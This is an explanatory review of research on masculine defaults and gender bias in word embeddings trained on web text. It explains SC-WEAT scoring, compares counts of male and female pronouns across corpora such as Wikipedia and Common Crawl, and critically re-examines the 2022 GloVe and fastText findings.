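# Masculine Defaults in Web-Scale Text Corpora and the Gender Bias of Word Embeddings

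## What is a masculine default, and how could word vectors show one?

Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. A program learns them from a large collection of text, called a corpus, by tracking which words occur near each other, and engineers use them in software that translates, searches or sorts documents. Because people wrote the text, the embeddings also reflect how people write about women and men. *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay et al., 2022) examined two widely used sets of English embeddings learned from web pages. Most of the most common words (77% of the top thousand in one set) were closer to words for men than to words for women, and the researchers took this as direct evidence of a "masculine default" in the English of the internet. Whether it is depends on what a masculine default is and what closeness between two lists of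 numbers measures.

### Men as the standard case

The term "masculine default" comes from psychology. Cheryan and Markus (2020), in *Masculine Defaults*, use it for a form of bias in which a culture values, rewards or treats as normal and necessary the traits that people associate with the male gender role. One of their examples is the computer science department at Harvey Mudd College in California, which used to favor students who could already program when they arrived. The preference was not explicitly about sex, but it favored men because more boys than girls take computing before college. The department split its introductory course by experience and changed several other practices, and women's share of its degrees rose from 10% in 2006 to 55% in 2016. Teleki, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Masculine Defaults via Gendered Discourse in Podcasts and Large Language Models*, use the term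 in the same sense and look for masculine ways of talking that are treated as normal in podcasts on business or video games.

Research on word vectors is mostly concerned with an older idea, that the ordinary human being is a man. Cheryan and Markus quote Simone de Beauvoir: "man represents both the positive and the neutral". Psychologists call the wider pattern androcentrism. *Is Man the Measure of All Things?* (Bailey, LaFrance and Dovidio, 2019) describes it as centring society on men, which makes men the gender-neutral standard and women the gender-specific case. Cheryan and Markus distinguish privileging men from privileging masculinity, and they study the second. Caliskan and colleagues borrow the term "masculine default" from them, but measuring which words lie near "he" and which near "she" bears more directly on men than on assertiveness or self-promotion. In what follows, a masculine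 default means treating men as the standard case of a person, so that women are the case speakers have to mark.

Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson introduced the linguistic term "mark" in the 1930s, Trubetzkoy for speech sounds and Jakobson for meanings. In one of Jakobson's examples, the Russian word *oslica* can only mean a female donkey, while *osël* can mean a male donkey or a donkey of either sex. *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)* (Haspelmath, 2006) gives "dog" and "bitch" as the English parallel.

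English treats people in much the same way. "Host" can refer to a man or a woman, but "hostess" refers only to a woman. The linguist Deborah Tannen says that endings such as "-ess" and "-ette" also add a hint of frivolity, and asks whether anyone would feel safe with a "doctorette". Where no ending exists, speakers add a word, as in "female doctor", "woman golfer" and "women's football". Freie Universität Berlin's *Asymmetrical Gender Marking* notes that speakers have no comparable habit for men in sport, and that Valerie Babb of Georgetown University drew attention in 1991 by naming a course "White Male Writers".

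There are exceptions, such as "male nanny". Among cattle, according to the encyclopedia entry *Marked and Unmarked Terms*, "cow" is the general word and "bull" the marked one. Speakers seem to mark whatever is unusual for the kind of thing they are talking about, which is close to Haspelmath's view. Haspelmath found twelve senses of "marked" in the linguistic literature and argues that linguists should drop the term, in many cases in favour of "rare" and "frequent". This objection matters when inferring a default from a corpus, because "female doctor" is longer than "doctor", narrower in meaning and presumably rarer in print, and these are separate facts. The rarity of female doctors in a text is not enough to show that "doctor" means a man.

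### Masculine generics and what readers make of them

A masculine generic is a male word that a speaker uses for a person of any or unknown gender, as in "each student must bring his own laptop". Psychologists can test whether readers take such words generically. In *Generic pronouns and sexist language*, Gastil (1990) had undergraduates read sentences aloud and describe the images that came to mind. Generic "he" brought up a disproportionate number of males, while plural "they" worked as a generic for both sexes.

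German offers a stronger test, because its nouns for occupations have masculine and feminine forms and the masculine plural is traditionally used for everyone. In a 2001 experiment by Dagmar Stahlberg and colleagues, people asked to name celebrities named more women when the question used a gender-inclusive form (roughly, "male and female politicians") than when it used the masculine. That study had only 90 participants, but *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) repeated it with 2,697 people in twelve laboratories and found the effect again. It also included a neutral wording as a control, and people named more women with the inclusive forms than with either the masculine or the neutral wording. Replacing the masculine with a neutral word may therefore not be enough to make people think of more women.

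English readers show something similar even when the text contains no male word. Gardner and Brown-Schmidt (2024), in *Biased inferences about gender from names*, asked participants to continue a short story about a character. When the character was called only "Smith", they overwhelmingly used "he". This could also be because writers do refer to men by last name more often than to women. But even with first names, participants wrote "she" less often than the actual distribution of those names among women and men would predict. The review *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns* reports the same male bias for expressions such as "the applicant", and even for the gender-neutral pronouns of Finnish and Turkish.

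Each of these experiments tests people one at a time, usually a few hundred of them. Researchers turned to word vectors because a corpus of web pages contains the writing of millions of people.

### How counts become vectors

Word vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from the 1950s that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), illustrates this with the word "ongchoi". A reader who sees the word near the phrases "sauteed with garlic" and "over rice", and has seen spinach and chard in similar contexts, can guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

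A program can do something similar by counting. It takes, say, the four words on either side of each occurrence of "cherry", counts them, and goes on through the whole corpus. The resulting row of counts is a vector for "cherry". Here are some of the counts that Jurafsky and Martin give for Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
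| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Anyone can see that the two fruits resemble each other. To get a number for the resemblance, one could multiply two rows entry by entry and add up the products, which gives the dot product. But the dot product favours frequent words. For "cherry" and "strawberry" it comes to 27,004, and for "cherry" and "information" to 44,443, simply because the counts for "information" are so large. As Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of university slides, explains, the dot product is biased by the length of the vectors. The usual remedy is to divide by both lengths:

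cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

Here |v| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of v. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. "Cherry" and "strawberry" now score 0.97, and "cherry" and "information" score 0.02.

Real count vectors have tens of thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero. A static word embedding compresses this kind of information into a much shorter vector, with 300 numbers in the sets discussed here. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, and words are compared by the angle between their vectors. "Static" means that each word has the same vector in every sentence, so "Apple" has one vector for both the company and a fruit named at the start of a sentence. Newer language models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word.

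In one such embedding, "scientist" has a cosine of 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead" (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022, *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*).

Caliskan and colleagues examined two sets of word vectors made by different methods. GloVe, short for Global Vectors, counts how often each pair of words occurs together, then adjusts the vectors until the dot product of two words' vectors is close to the logarithm of the words' probability of occurring together. fastText, from researchers at Facebook, goes through the text predicting words from their neighbours, and after each poor prediction it adjusts the vectors slightly to improve the next one. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore end up with similar vectors. fastText can also build a word's vector from fragments of its spelling, which helps with rare words.

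GloVe and fastText both learned from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows by repeated snapshots. GloVe's text runs to 2014 and fastText's to May 2017. Bailey and colleagues report that the May 2017 snapshot alone holds over 630 billion words from 2.96 billion pages, and that its contents are undocumented. They expect it to include blogs and discussion forums alongside pages from the media, companies and governments, mostly in English. The archive contains what a crawler could reach, so it isn't a representative sample of what English speakers write, let alone of what they say to each other.

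### Mentions, descriptions and defaults

Suppose the vector for "doctor" turns out to lie closer to "he" than to "she". More than one kind of text could produce that.

Writers follow a masculine default when they write "doctor" for a man, "female doctor" for a woman, and "he" for any doctor whose sex they do not know. They could do this even in a corpus that mentions men and women equally often and shows them doing the same work, so a masculine default is distinct from unequal representation and from stereotypes. Representation is how often a corpus mentions men and women, whatever it says about them, and it is unequal if there are 70 sentences about men for every 30 about women. A stereotype is a difference in the words that surround men and women, as when the men fight battles and the women bake.

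Real text mixes these, which makes even simple counts hard to interpret. Bailey and colleagues point out that "he" outnumbers "she" in news coverage and in books, but that some of the surplus may come from the old grammatical convention of writing "he" for an unknown person rather than from more mentions of men. They prefer vectors because vectors reflect the contexts in which a word appears as well as how often it appears.

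That is an advantage, but it does not by itself show which of the three is at work. Caliskan and colleagues interpret the male lean of the vectors as a sign that web text consists mainly of content related to men, which is a claim about representation. In the same sentence, they also interpret it as evidence of a masculine default. Cosine similarity does not settle the question either. It ignores vector length, which removes most of the effect of frequency when the vectors are raw counts, but in a learned embedding frequency can also affect a vector's direction.

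Marking also makes a masculine default harder to measure. When someone writes "female doctor", the word "female" appears right beside "doctor", so plain counts of neighbouring words tie the occupation to a female word. A strong masculine default could then make "doctor" look more female than it otherwise would, while each generic "he" in the same text has the opposite effect. A stronger default therefore need not make the word's measured association more male.

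### The SC-WEAT

The measurement that Caliskan and colleagues use is the Single-Category Word Embedding Association Test, or SC-WEAT. It descends from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with categories; cosines take the place of reaction times. The test needs one target word, which can be any word in the vocabulary, and two fixed lists of gender words:

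- Female: female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter, sister
- Male: male, he, him, his, man, boy, son, brother

The method requires at least eight words per list. The lists cover only women and men. Caliskan and colleagues leave non-binary gender to later work because, they say, methods for studying it in text are still at an early stage.

The program computes the cosine between the target word and each of the sixteen gender words, and from these an effect size:

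ES(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / [standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B]

In this formula, w is the target word, A is the female list and B is the male list. A positive result means that the word lies closer to the words for women than to the words for men, and a negative result means the reverse. The researchers use the statistician Jacob Cohen's labels for the size of the result, regardless of sign: 0.20 is small, 0.50 is medium and 0.80 is large. They treat sizes under 0.20 as null.

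If a target word's cosines average 0.25 with the female list and 0.30 with the male list, and the standard deviation over all sixteen cosines is 0.06, the effect size is (0.25 − 0.30) / 0.06, or about −0.83. By Cohen's labels this is a large association with men, although the raw gap between the two averages is only 0.05.

The contrast comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose another word averages 0.25 and 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its raw gap is twice as wide, yet its effect size is about −0.67, which is only medium. A word that lies at nearly the same distance from all sixteen gender words can therefore score as strongly gendered because of a very small difference. Cohen's labels apply only roughly to these scores, because his measure usually divides by the spread within each group, while SC-WEAT divides by the spread over both lists together. That spread includes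 the gap between the lists, so the score can't go much beyond 2 in either direction.

In earlier work that Caliskan and colleagues cite, the gender scores of occupation words correlated highly with statistics on who holds those jobs, and the scores of first names with census data on who bears them. These correlations are good reason to trust the order in which the test ranks words, such as "nurse" scoring as more female than "carpenter", but they don't check where zero lies. If something other than meaning pushed every word a little towards the male list, the order would stay the same and the correlations would remain high, but the share of words on the male side of zero, which is what the 77% measures, would rise.

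## How often are men and women mentioned in large text corpora?

The word vectors may lean male simply because the text mentions men more often than women. Counting words is the most direct way to check. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted all sixteen SC-WEAT gender words in the English Wikipedia of April 2021. Their corpus contained about 1.7 billion words after they removed articles with fewer than 50 words.

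| Male words | Count | Female words | Count | Male-to-female ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 11,815,189 | she | 3,517,570 | 3.4 |
| him, his | 11,414,670 | her, hers | 3,726,114 | 3.1 |
| man | 443,881 | woman | 236,954 | 1.9 |
| son | 541,828 | daughter | 294,043 | 1.8 |
| brother | 287,544 | sister | 179,511 | 1.6 |
| boy | 124,326 | girl | 141,616 | 0.9 |
| male | 181,471 | female | 282,159 | 0.6 |
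| all eight | 24,808,909 | all eight | 8,377,967 | 3.0 |

The male words occur about 24.8 million times and the female words about 8.4 million times, a ratio of almost 3 to 1. Most of the surplus comes from pronouns. "He", "him" and "his" outnumber "she", "her" and "hers" by 3.2 to 1, while the ratio for the other five pairs together is only 1.4 to 1. The ratio therefore depends a good deal on which words are counted. Bailey and colleagues, for example, found no difference in frequency between the words they used for men and those they used for women. A long biography can also repeat "he" a hundred times for the same man, so pronoun counts don't measure how many people are mentioned.

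Wikipedia otherwise mentions men far more than women, but "girl" is slightly more common there than "boy", and "female" is much more common than "male". The second result could arise if writers specify gender more often for women, putting "the first female astronaut" for a woman but just "astronaut" for a man. The difference is even larger relative to how often Wikipedia mentions each gender, with one "female" for every 26 female pronouns but only one "male" for every 128 male pronouns.

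This is consistent with a masculine default but doesn't prove one. "Male" and "female" can describe animals and plants too, and the counts don't show which nouns they modify. Writers may also specify "female astronaut" because few astronauts are women.

### Pronouns in other corpora

Wikipedia might not be typical of what people write. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) compares it with three other corpora that developers had used to train language models: the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, which consists of news text; BooksCorpus, a collection of books; and WebText, a set of web pages that OpenAI assembled for GPT-2 and released only in part. Tan and Celis counted the sentences in each corpus with at least one male pronoun and those with at least one female pronoun.

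*ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) counts whole documents, such as web pages or encyclopedia articles, and reports the percentage that contain each kind of pronoun. Its corpora include nearly 642 million documents from Common Crawl, the archive used to train GloVe and fastText.

| Corpus | Unit | Male pronouns | Female pronouns | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | sentences | 16.3 million | 4.82 million | 3.4 | Tan and Celis |
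| 1 Billion Word | sentences | 5.37 million | 1.62 million | 3.3 | Tan and Celis |
| WebText (part) | sentences | 299,000 | 95,500 | 3.1 | Tan and Celis |
| BooksCorpus | sentences | 18.7 million | 13.5 million | 1.4 | Tan and Celis |
| Hacker News | documents | 27.3% | 7.2% | 3.8 | Esiobu and colleagues |
| Wikipedia | documents | 39.5% | 14.4% | 2.7 | Esiobu and colleagues |
| OpenWebText2 | documents | 52.5% | 23.6% | 2.2 | Esiobu and colleagues |
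| Common Crawl | documents | 47.9% | 26.6% | 1.8 | Esiobu and colleagues |

Male pronouns outnumber female pronouns in every corpus studied, but by very different margins. The gap is widest on Hacker News, a site for sharing and discussing technology news. It is narrowest in BooksCorpus, and Tan and Celis suggest that fiction may represent men and women more equally. This is a guess, because they didn't compare fiction with other books.

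The ratio also depends on whether a study counts sentences or documents. An article that contains "he" fifty times and "she" once counts once for each in a tally of documents, which hides the imbalance within it. This may be why the ratio for Wikipedia is 3.4 to 1 by sentences and 2.7 to 1 by documents, although the two teams may have used copies from different years. For the same reason, the ratio of 1.8 to 1 by documents for Common Crawl may understate the imbalance in word counts, which matters because GloVe and fastText learn from words.

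Other counts of pretraining data (the text on which developers first train a language model) are in the same range. Meta's report on one of its models, *Llama 2* (2023), found male pronouns in 50.7% and female pronouns in 28.5% of English documents that contain at least one form of "he", "she" or "they", again about 1.8 to 1. For Google's earlier model PaLM, Esiobu and colleagues quote figures of 30% and 14%, or roughly 2 to 1. *BeanCounter* (2024), which describes a corpus of business filings, reports 48.5% and 29.8% among filings with such pronouns, or 1.6 to 1.

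Male and female nouns, like pronouns, differ in frequency. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a public collection of filtered Common Crawl pages, reports that "man" appeared much more often than "woman" in samples of about ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), however, found 7.7% more female than male words in the examples that developers used to fine-tune the language model OLMo 3 after its pretraining, as described in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*.

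"Female" is also more common than "male" outside Wikipedia. In Common Crawl, Esiobu and colleagues found "female" in 3.49% of documents and "male" in 2.70%. In the Llama 2 data, among documents with any term for gender or sex, half contain "female" and 39% contain "male". Both teams suggest that marking explains the difference, but neither tested this.

Relative to pronouns of the same gender, "female" is more than three times as common as "male" on Hacker News, and more than twice as common in each of the other three corpora. Hacker News has about 13 documents with "female" for every 100 with a female pronoun, and about 4 with "male" for every 100 with a male pronoun. It looks like an exception in the raw counts, with "male" in 1.05% of documents and "female" in 0.94%, but it also has very few female pronouns. A site that rarely mentions women has fewer occasions to describe them as "female".

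### How mentions affect counts of occupations

Tan and Celis also recorded how often their sentences contain words for stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations. Their Wikipedia figures show how unequal representation can get mixed up with stereotypes.

Stereotypically female occupations appear in 3.39% of sentences with a male pronoun and 3.39% of sentences with a female pronoun, so by percentage they are equally associated with both sexes. But because far more sentences contain male pronouns, these occupations appear with male pronouns in about 553,000 sentences and with female pronouns in only about 163,000. Anyone who looked only at these totals would conclude that the jobs are mostly men's.

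Stereotypically male occupations appear in about 531,000 sentences with male pronouns (3.26% of such sentences) and 92,000 with female pronouns (1.90%). The ratio of these counts is 5.8 to 1, compared with 3.4 to 1 for stereotypically female occupations. Both kinds of occupation appear more often with men because Wikipedia mentions men more, and the stereotype is visible only in the difference between the two ratios.

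This pattern varies between corpora. In the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, sentences with male pronouns contain stereotypically male occupations more than twice as often as stereotypically female ones (3.40% against 1.52%), while sentences with female pronouns contain the two about equally often. In BooksCorpus, stereotypically male occupations are more common with both male and female pronouns.

### Counting people in languages with grammatical gender

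A short list of words works passably well in English because English marks gender mainly on pronouns and a few nouns such as "woman" and "boy". In Spanish, every noun has a gender, including *la mesa* (the table, feminine) and *el coche* (the car, masculine). Counting all feminine words would therefore include words for objects, such as tables, and counting only the Spanish for "she" and "woman" would miss *la enfermera*, a female nurse.

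Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, had a language model do the sorting. They gave GPT-4 Turbo one sentence at a time, with a few worked examples, and asked it to:

- find every noun and pronoun,
- decide whether each one refers to a person, and
- give its grammatical gender.

In *El presidente está en la reunión* ("The president is in the meeting"), *presidente* is masculine and refers to a person, while *reunión* is feminine but does not, so only *presidente* counts towards the total. The researchers left out adjectives, whose gender usually follows the noun.

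They first compared five language models on 100 Spanish and 100 Valencian sentences that they had labelled by hand. Valencian is spoken in eastern Spain and has far less text available than Spanish. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an F-score of 90% in Spanish and 84% in Valencian. The F-score combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers that it found. At these scores, the model still made a fair number of errors, particularly in Valencian.

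For the main count, the researchers drew two random samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each of four collections of Spanish and English translations. They used the language model for the Spanish and a list of nine male and nine female words for the English.

| Collection | English, male-to-female | Spanish, male-to-female |
|---|---|---|
| Europarl (European Parliament debates) | 1.39 and 1.46 | 3.98 and 3.94 |
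| CCAligned (pages from Common Crawl) | 1.07 and 1.07 | 4.03 and 4.54 |
| Global Voices (news and stories) | 1.43 and 1.43 | 4.48 and 4.39 |
| WMT-News (news) | 3.08 and 3.44 | 6.04 and 5.22 |

In Valencian official bulletins and parliamentary records, the ratio ran from 2.0 to 2.9.

The Spanish and English sentences are translations of each other, so they should mention the same people, but the Spanish ratios are much higher. Derner and colleagues warn against comparing the columns directly because the methods differ. An English word list misses anyone who appears only as "the president" or "a teacher", while the Spanish method counts *el presidente* as male.

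The program also counts masculine plurals as male, even though *los profesores* can mean either a group of male teachers or a mixed group. The researchers defend this by arguing that naming both (*profesores y profesoras*) is now preferred in Spanish, so the generic masculine is itself a kind of under-representation. In the terms used here, however, their ratio combines representation with a masculine default. It reliably shows that masculine words for people dominate Spanish text, but not how many of those people were men. Words with a fixed gender, such as *la persona* ("the person"), cause a smaller problem. The program counts them by their grammatical gender, whoever they refer to, and they made up 5.8% of the Spanish data.

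The English figure for CCAligned is also surprisingly even, at 1.07 to 1, given that Esiobu and colleagues found 1.8 to 1 in Common Crawl. The samples are small, the word lists differ, and CCAligned includes only text that exists in two languages, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the ratio for the web as a whole.

### Where the imbalance comes from

Men are mentioned more often partly because writers choose more men as subjects. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research by Wagner and colleagues, which found that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies were about women. That is more than 4.5 biographies of men for each biography of a woman, a larger imbalance than the 3.2 to 1 ratio of male to female pronouns in the whole encyclopedia, although the two measurements may come from different years. Biographies could therefore account for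 much of the surplus of "he", but how much is unknown because the pronoun counts don't separate biographies from other articles, and a man's biography may also mention his mother, wife and daughters.

*Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) measures this more directly for news, using a program that links pronouns and other mentions to the individuals in an article. In articles from 2023, the program assigned male pronouns to 9,194 people and female pronouns to 6,892, so men made up 57% of the total. Men received an even larger share of the mentions, 61%, because the articles referred to each man about 6.1 times on average and to each woman about 5.2 times. Men were also the source of about 1.6 times as many direct quotations as women.

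Thaler and colleagues tested whether text simply reflects who does which job, using Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI released with its language model OLMo. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" was the most female, at 84.8%.

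For most occupations, women's share in the text was lower than their share of the actual workforce in US labour statistics. Sectors that employ mostly women were close to even in the text, while construction, computing and management were heavily male. The labour market can explain why some occupations are more male than others, but not the whole imbalance. The comparison is limited because Dolma contains text from outside the United States and from earlier decades, when fewer women held many of these jobs.

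Some of the remaining gap may come from masculine generics, but these English counts can't be used to estimate how much, because none of them separates a generic "he" from a "he" that refers to a particular man. The Spanish ratios include masculine plurals, also without a separate count.

Developers also discard many web pages before training a model, and this could change the balance between mentions of men and women. The Llama 2 team did no additional filtering of its datasets, partly to avoid accidentally erasing some demographic groups, but its report does not measure how many mentions of women a filter would have removed. FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb that keeps only pages with a high score for educational value, has a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb and a smaller share about business and entertainment.

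"Man" was much more common than "woman" in the samples from both versions, but the filter changed which words were characteristic of "woman". These include "love", "dating" and "family" in the original version, and "pregnancy", "cancer" and "mother" in the educational version.

### From counts to models

A model trained on a corpus that mentions men more often than women might do the same. Derner and colleagues tested this by continuing to train three small language models on made-up stories. One set of 5,000 sentences was only about men, another was only about women, and a third was evenly mixed. The researchers trained the models only briefly, for fewer than 20 steps, and then had them write short stories.

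Before the extra training, every model mentioned men more often than women in English, Spanish and Valencian. Training on stories about men increased the imbalance. For one version of Llama 3.1 writing in Valencian, the ratio of male to female mentions rose from 3.2 to 6.6. The mixed stories brought the ratios closer to even, and the stories about women brought them closest. The single-gender training sets were far more extreme than any natural corpus, with about 100 references to one gender for each reference to the other. The experiment shows that the balance of mentions in training text can affect the balance in a model's output, but it does not show how large the effect is at a ratio of 2 or 3 to 1.

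Esiobu and colleagues found no strong evidence of a link between how often a corpus uses the terms for various groups and how biased a model is towards those groups. Across all the terms they counted, frequencies varied least for gender and sex and most for age, yet the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 had its highest bias score for gender and its lowest for age. The comparison covered only four categories (gender and sex, age, race, and religion), and the models they scored were trained on different text from the corpora they counted.

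## What did the 2022 study of GloVe and fastText find?

Caliskan and colleagues gave each word an SC-WEAT score and counted how many words scored above and below zero. They couldn't count mentions of men and women because they had the finished vectors but not the text used to train GloVe and fastText.

GloVe's vectors come from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl and cover 2.2 million words, while fastText's come from 600 billion tokens and cover 2 million words. Both vocabularies include numbers, abbreviations, brand names and fragments of other languages. They are also case-sensitive, so "Bake" and "bake" have separate vectors. Both are ordered from most to least frequent word, so the researchers knew each word's rank but not its count. They scored the 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 most frequent words in each.

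### How many words lean male, and by how much

Each pair of GloVe results gives the number of words closer to the female list, then the number closer to the male list.

| Most frequent words | Any lean | At least 0.20 | At least 0.50 | At least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 / 93 | 2 / 75 | 1 / 15 | 1 / 6 |
| 1,000 | 226 / 774 | 117 / 578 | 37 / 178 | 17 / 49 |
| 10,000 | 3,503 / 6,497 | 2,343 / 5,008 | 1,229 / 2,686 | 611 / 1,187 |
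| 100,000 | 45,033 / 54,967 | 34,170 / 43,568 | 20,671 / 27,272 | 11,373 / 14,369 |

Each row includes the words in the rows above it. Without this overlap, the trend is steeper, with 93% of the first hundred words leaning male, then 76% of the next 900, 64% of the next 9,000 and 54% of the next 90,000. The male lean is weaker in fastText, at 65% of the top thousand words, and the researchers suggest that the representation of women had improved by 2017.

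The 77% in the researchers' summary is the 774 words in the second row, which include every word on the male side of zero, however small its score. By the researchers' own labels, words with scores under 0.20 have no real lean. That applies to 196 of the 774 words and to 109 of the 226 on the female side, which leaves 578 male words, 117 female words and 305 that are neither. At a threshold of 0.50, only 178 male words and 37 female words remain, so fewer than a quarter of the 774 words have even a medium association with men.

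The imbalance persists at higher thresholds. Men's share of the gendered words in the top thousand is 83% at thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50, and 74% at 0.80.

The most common words are the most likely to lean male, but they lean less strongly than rarer words. Only 16 of the top 100 words reach 0.50 in either direction, compared with 22% of the top 1,000, 39% of the top 10,000 and 48% of the top 100,000. In any large English corpus, most of the top 100 are words such as "the", "of" and "with", which occur in sentences about everybody. We can probably learn little about how people write about men from a faint male association of "of". Valentini and colleagues also found that frequent words lean male even in embeddings trained on randomly shuffled text.

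### Which kinds of page the words come from

Caliskan and colleagues then examined what the more strongly gendered words were about. For each gender, they took the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words with a statistically significant score of at least 0.50 and sorted them into eleven clusters with K-means, a standard clustering method. It places eleven points among the vectors, assigns each word to the nearest point, moves each point to the average position of its words, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers then read the clusters and named them.

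| Female clusters | Examples | Male clusters | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising words | CLICK, FREE, SAVE | Adventure and music | Battle, Guitar, Retrieved |
| Beauty and appearance | dress, jewelry, stylish | Big tech | Forums, Linux, Server |
| Celebrities and modeling | blogger, checkout, coupon | Engineering and automotive | Engine, Honda, Tools |
| Cooking and kitchen | baking, recipe, vanilla | Engineering and electronics | circuit, repair, software |
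| Fashion and lifestyle | Boutique, Decor, Shoes | God and religion | Bible, century, king |
| Female names | Amanda, Susan, actress | Male names | Kevin, Robert, CEO |
| Health and relationships | cancer, marriage, nurse | Non-English tokens | del, que, van |
| Luxury and lifestyle | balcony, spa, vacations | Numbers, dates and metrics | 1500, acres, pp. |
| Obscene adult material | lingerie, teen, webcam | Sports | coach, league, score |
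| Sexual profanities | Amateur, Movies, Wife | Sports and cities | Baseball, Boston, NFL |
| Web article titles | Diet, Newsletter, Privacy | War and violence | army, minister, prison |

At most 178 of the thousand male words and 37 of the thousand female words are among the thousand most common words in the vocabulary, which are the words that the 77% figure covers. Strongly female words are scarcer among common words, so the female list includes more of the less common ones, and the two lists are not matched for frequency.

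Names make up about a sixth of each list, as one would expect from a test of gender. "CEO", "Chairman", "Captain", "Governor" and "Mayor" cluster with the male names, while "actress", "singer", "Miss", "Mommy" and "Married" cluster with the female ones.

Many of the other words look like the standard wording of particular kinds of website rather than descriptions of men and women. The "celebrities and modeling" cluster includes "checkout", "shipping", "template", "widget" and "null", which are typical of online shops and blogs. Even "WITH", "OR" and "VERY" lean female when written in capitals, presumably because advertisements often use capitals. Among the male-leaning words, "replies", "Forums", "Error" and "GMT" suggest discussion boards and software help, while "Retrieved" and "contribs" look like they come from Wikipedia's footnotes and editing pages.

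Caliskan and colleagues also noticed that nearly every cluster is either all capitalized or all lower-case. They suggest that capitalized words come more often from titles and headings. Capitalization is the main difference between the two pornographic clusters.

The vocabulary still includes the gender words, and their clusters suggest how a type of page can shift the scores. "Girl" is in one of the pornographic clusters, along with "teen", "movies" and "webcam". "She", "her" and "woman" are in "health and relationships", while "he", "himself" and "man" are in "God and religion". SC-WEAT averages over eight words per gender, so words from pornographic sites can score as female mainly because they are close to "girl", even if they are no closer to "daughter" than to "son". Religious words may score as male for a similar reason, since religious text uses "He", "Father" and "Son" for God.

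The researchers interpret the clusters as stereotypes. They write that the beauty and kitchen words reflect an expectation that women be submissive and passive, and that "girl" and "Mom" have taken on sexual meanings from their contexts. They also note that "Asian" appears among the sexual words. The point about contexts is well supported, because a word's vector comes from its contexts. But "cinnamon" and "teaspoon" probably lean female because recipe pages use more female words than other pages do, which can happen without the recipes describing women as passive.

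### How much of the web is on each side

Two of the eleven female clusters are pornographic, and they hold about 107 of the thousand female words. Pornography makes up a much smaller part of the web. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, searched 5.8 million pages from a Common Crawl snapshot of late 2020 for words and phrases taken from adult websites. They found at least one in 2.36% of the pages and three or more in 1.36%. A small amount of text can evidently supply a disproportionate share of the list if its vocabulary is distinctive and it is mostly about women.

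The same goes for the other clusters, as a breakdown in *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers used a language model to label web pages, trained smaller programs to imitate the labels, and sorted 200 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl text by topic and format. Sport accounts for 7.3% of the text, religion for 4.8%, fashion and beauty for only 2.4%, and adult content for 1.1%. Personal blogs are the largest format at 22.9%, followed by product pages at 11.5%.

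These figures allow a rough check on whether the web is mainly about men's subjects. About 28% of the text is on topics that resemble the female clusters (health, home and hobbies, social life, food, travel, fashion, and adult content), and about 40% is on topics that resemble the male clusters (politics, sport, religion, science, crime, games, transport, software and hardware). The rest, including entertainment, finance and education, fits neither group well. The imbalance of 40 to 28 is much smaller than 77 to 23, although someone else might sort the topics differently, and this corpus is newer and probably more heavily filtered than GloVe's.

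### Are men verbs and women adjectives?

In their summary, Caliskan and colleagues write that the top male words are "typically verbs", such as "fight" and "overpower", while the top female words are typically adjectives and adverbs, such as "giving" and "emotionally". They connect the verbs with the stereotype that men are active, and the adjectives with markedness, the idea that women need more description because they are not the default gender.

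The study's tables show a different pattern. The researchers took up to 10,000 each of the most frequent female-biased and male-biased words and labelled their parts of speech with a program called Flair. The female count again comes first.

| Part of speech | GloVe, first 1,000 | GloVe, first 10,000 | fastText, first 1,000 | fastText, first 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 778 / 768 | 7,819 / 7,844 | 833 / 843 | 8,581 / 8,109 |
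| Verbs | 53 / 66 | 769 / 594 | 63 / 54 | 482 / 613 |
| Adjectives | 113 / 66 | 857 / 495 | 63 / 46 | 570 / 524 |
| Adverbs | 16 / 5 | 133 / 45 | 10 / 6 | 55 / 69 |
| Other | 40 / 95 | 422 / 1,022 | 31 / 51 | 312 / 685 |

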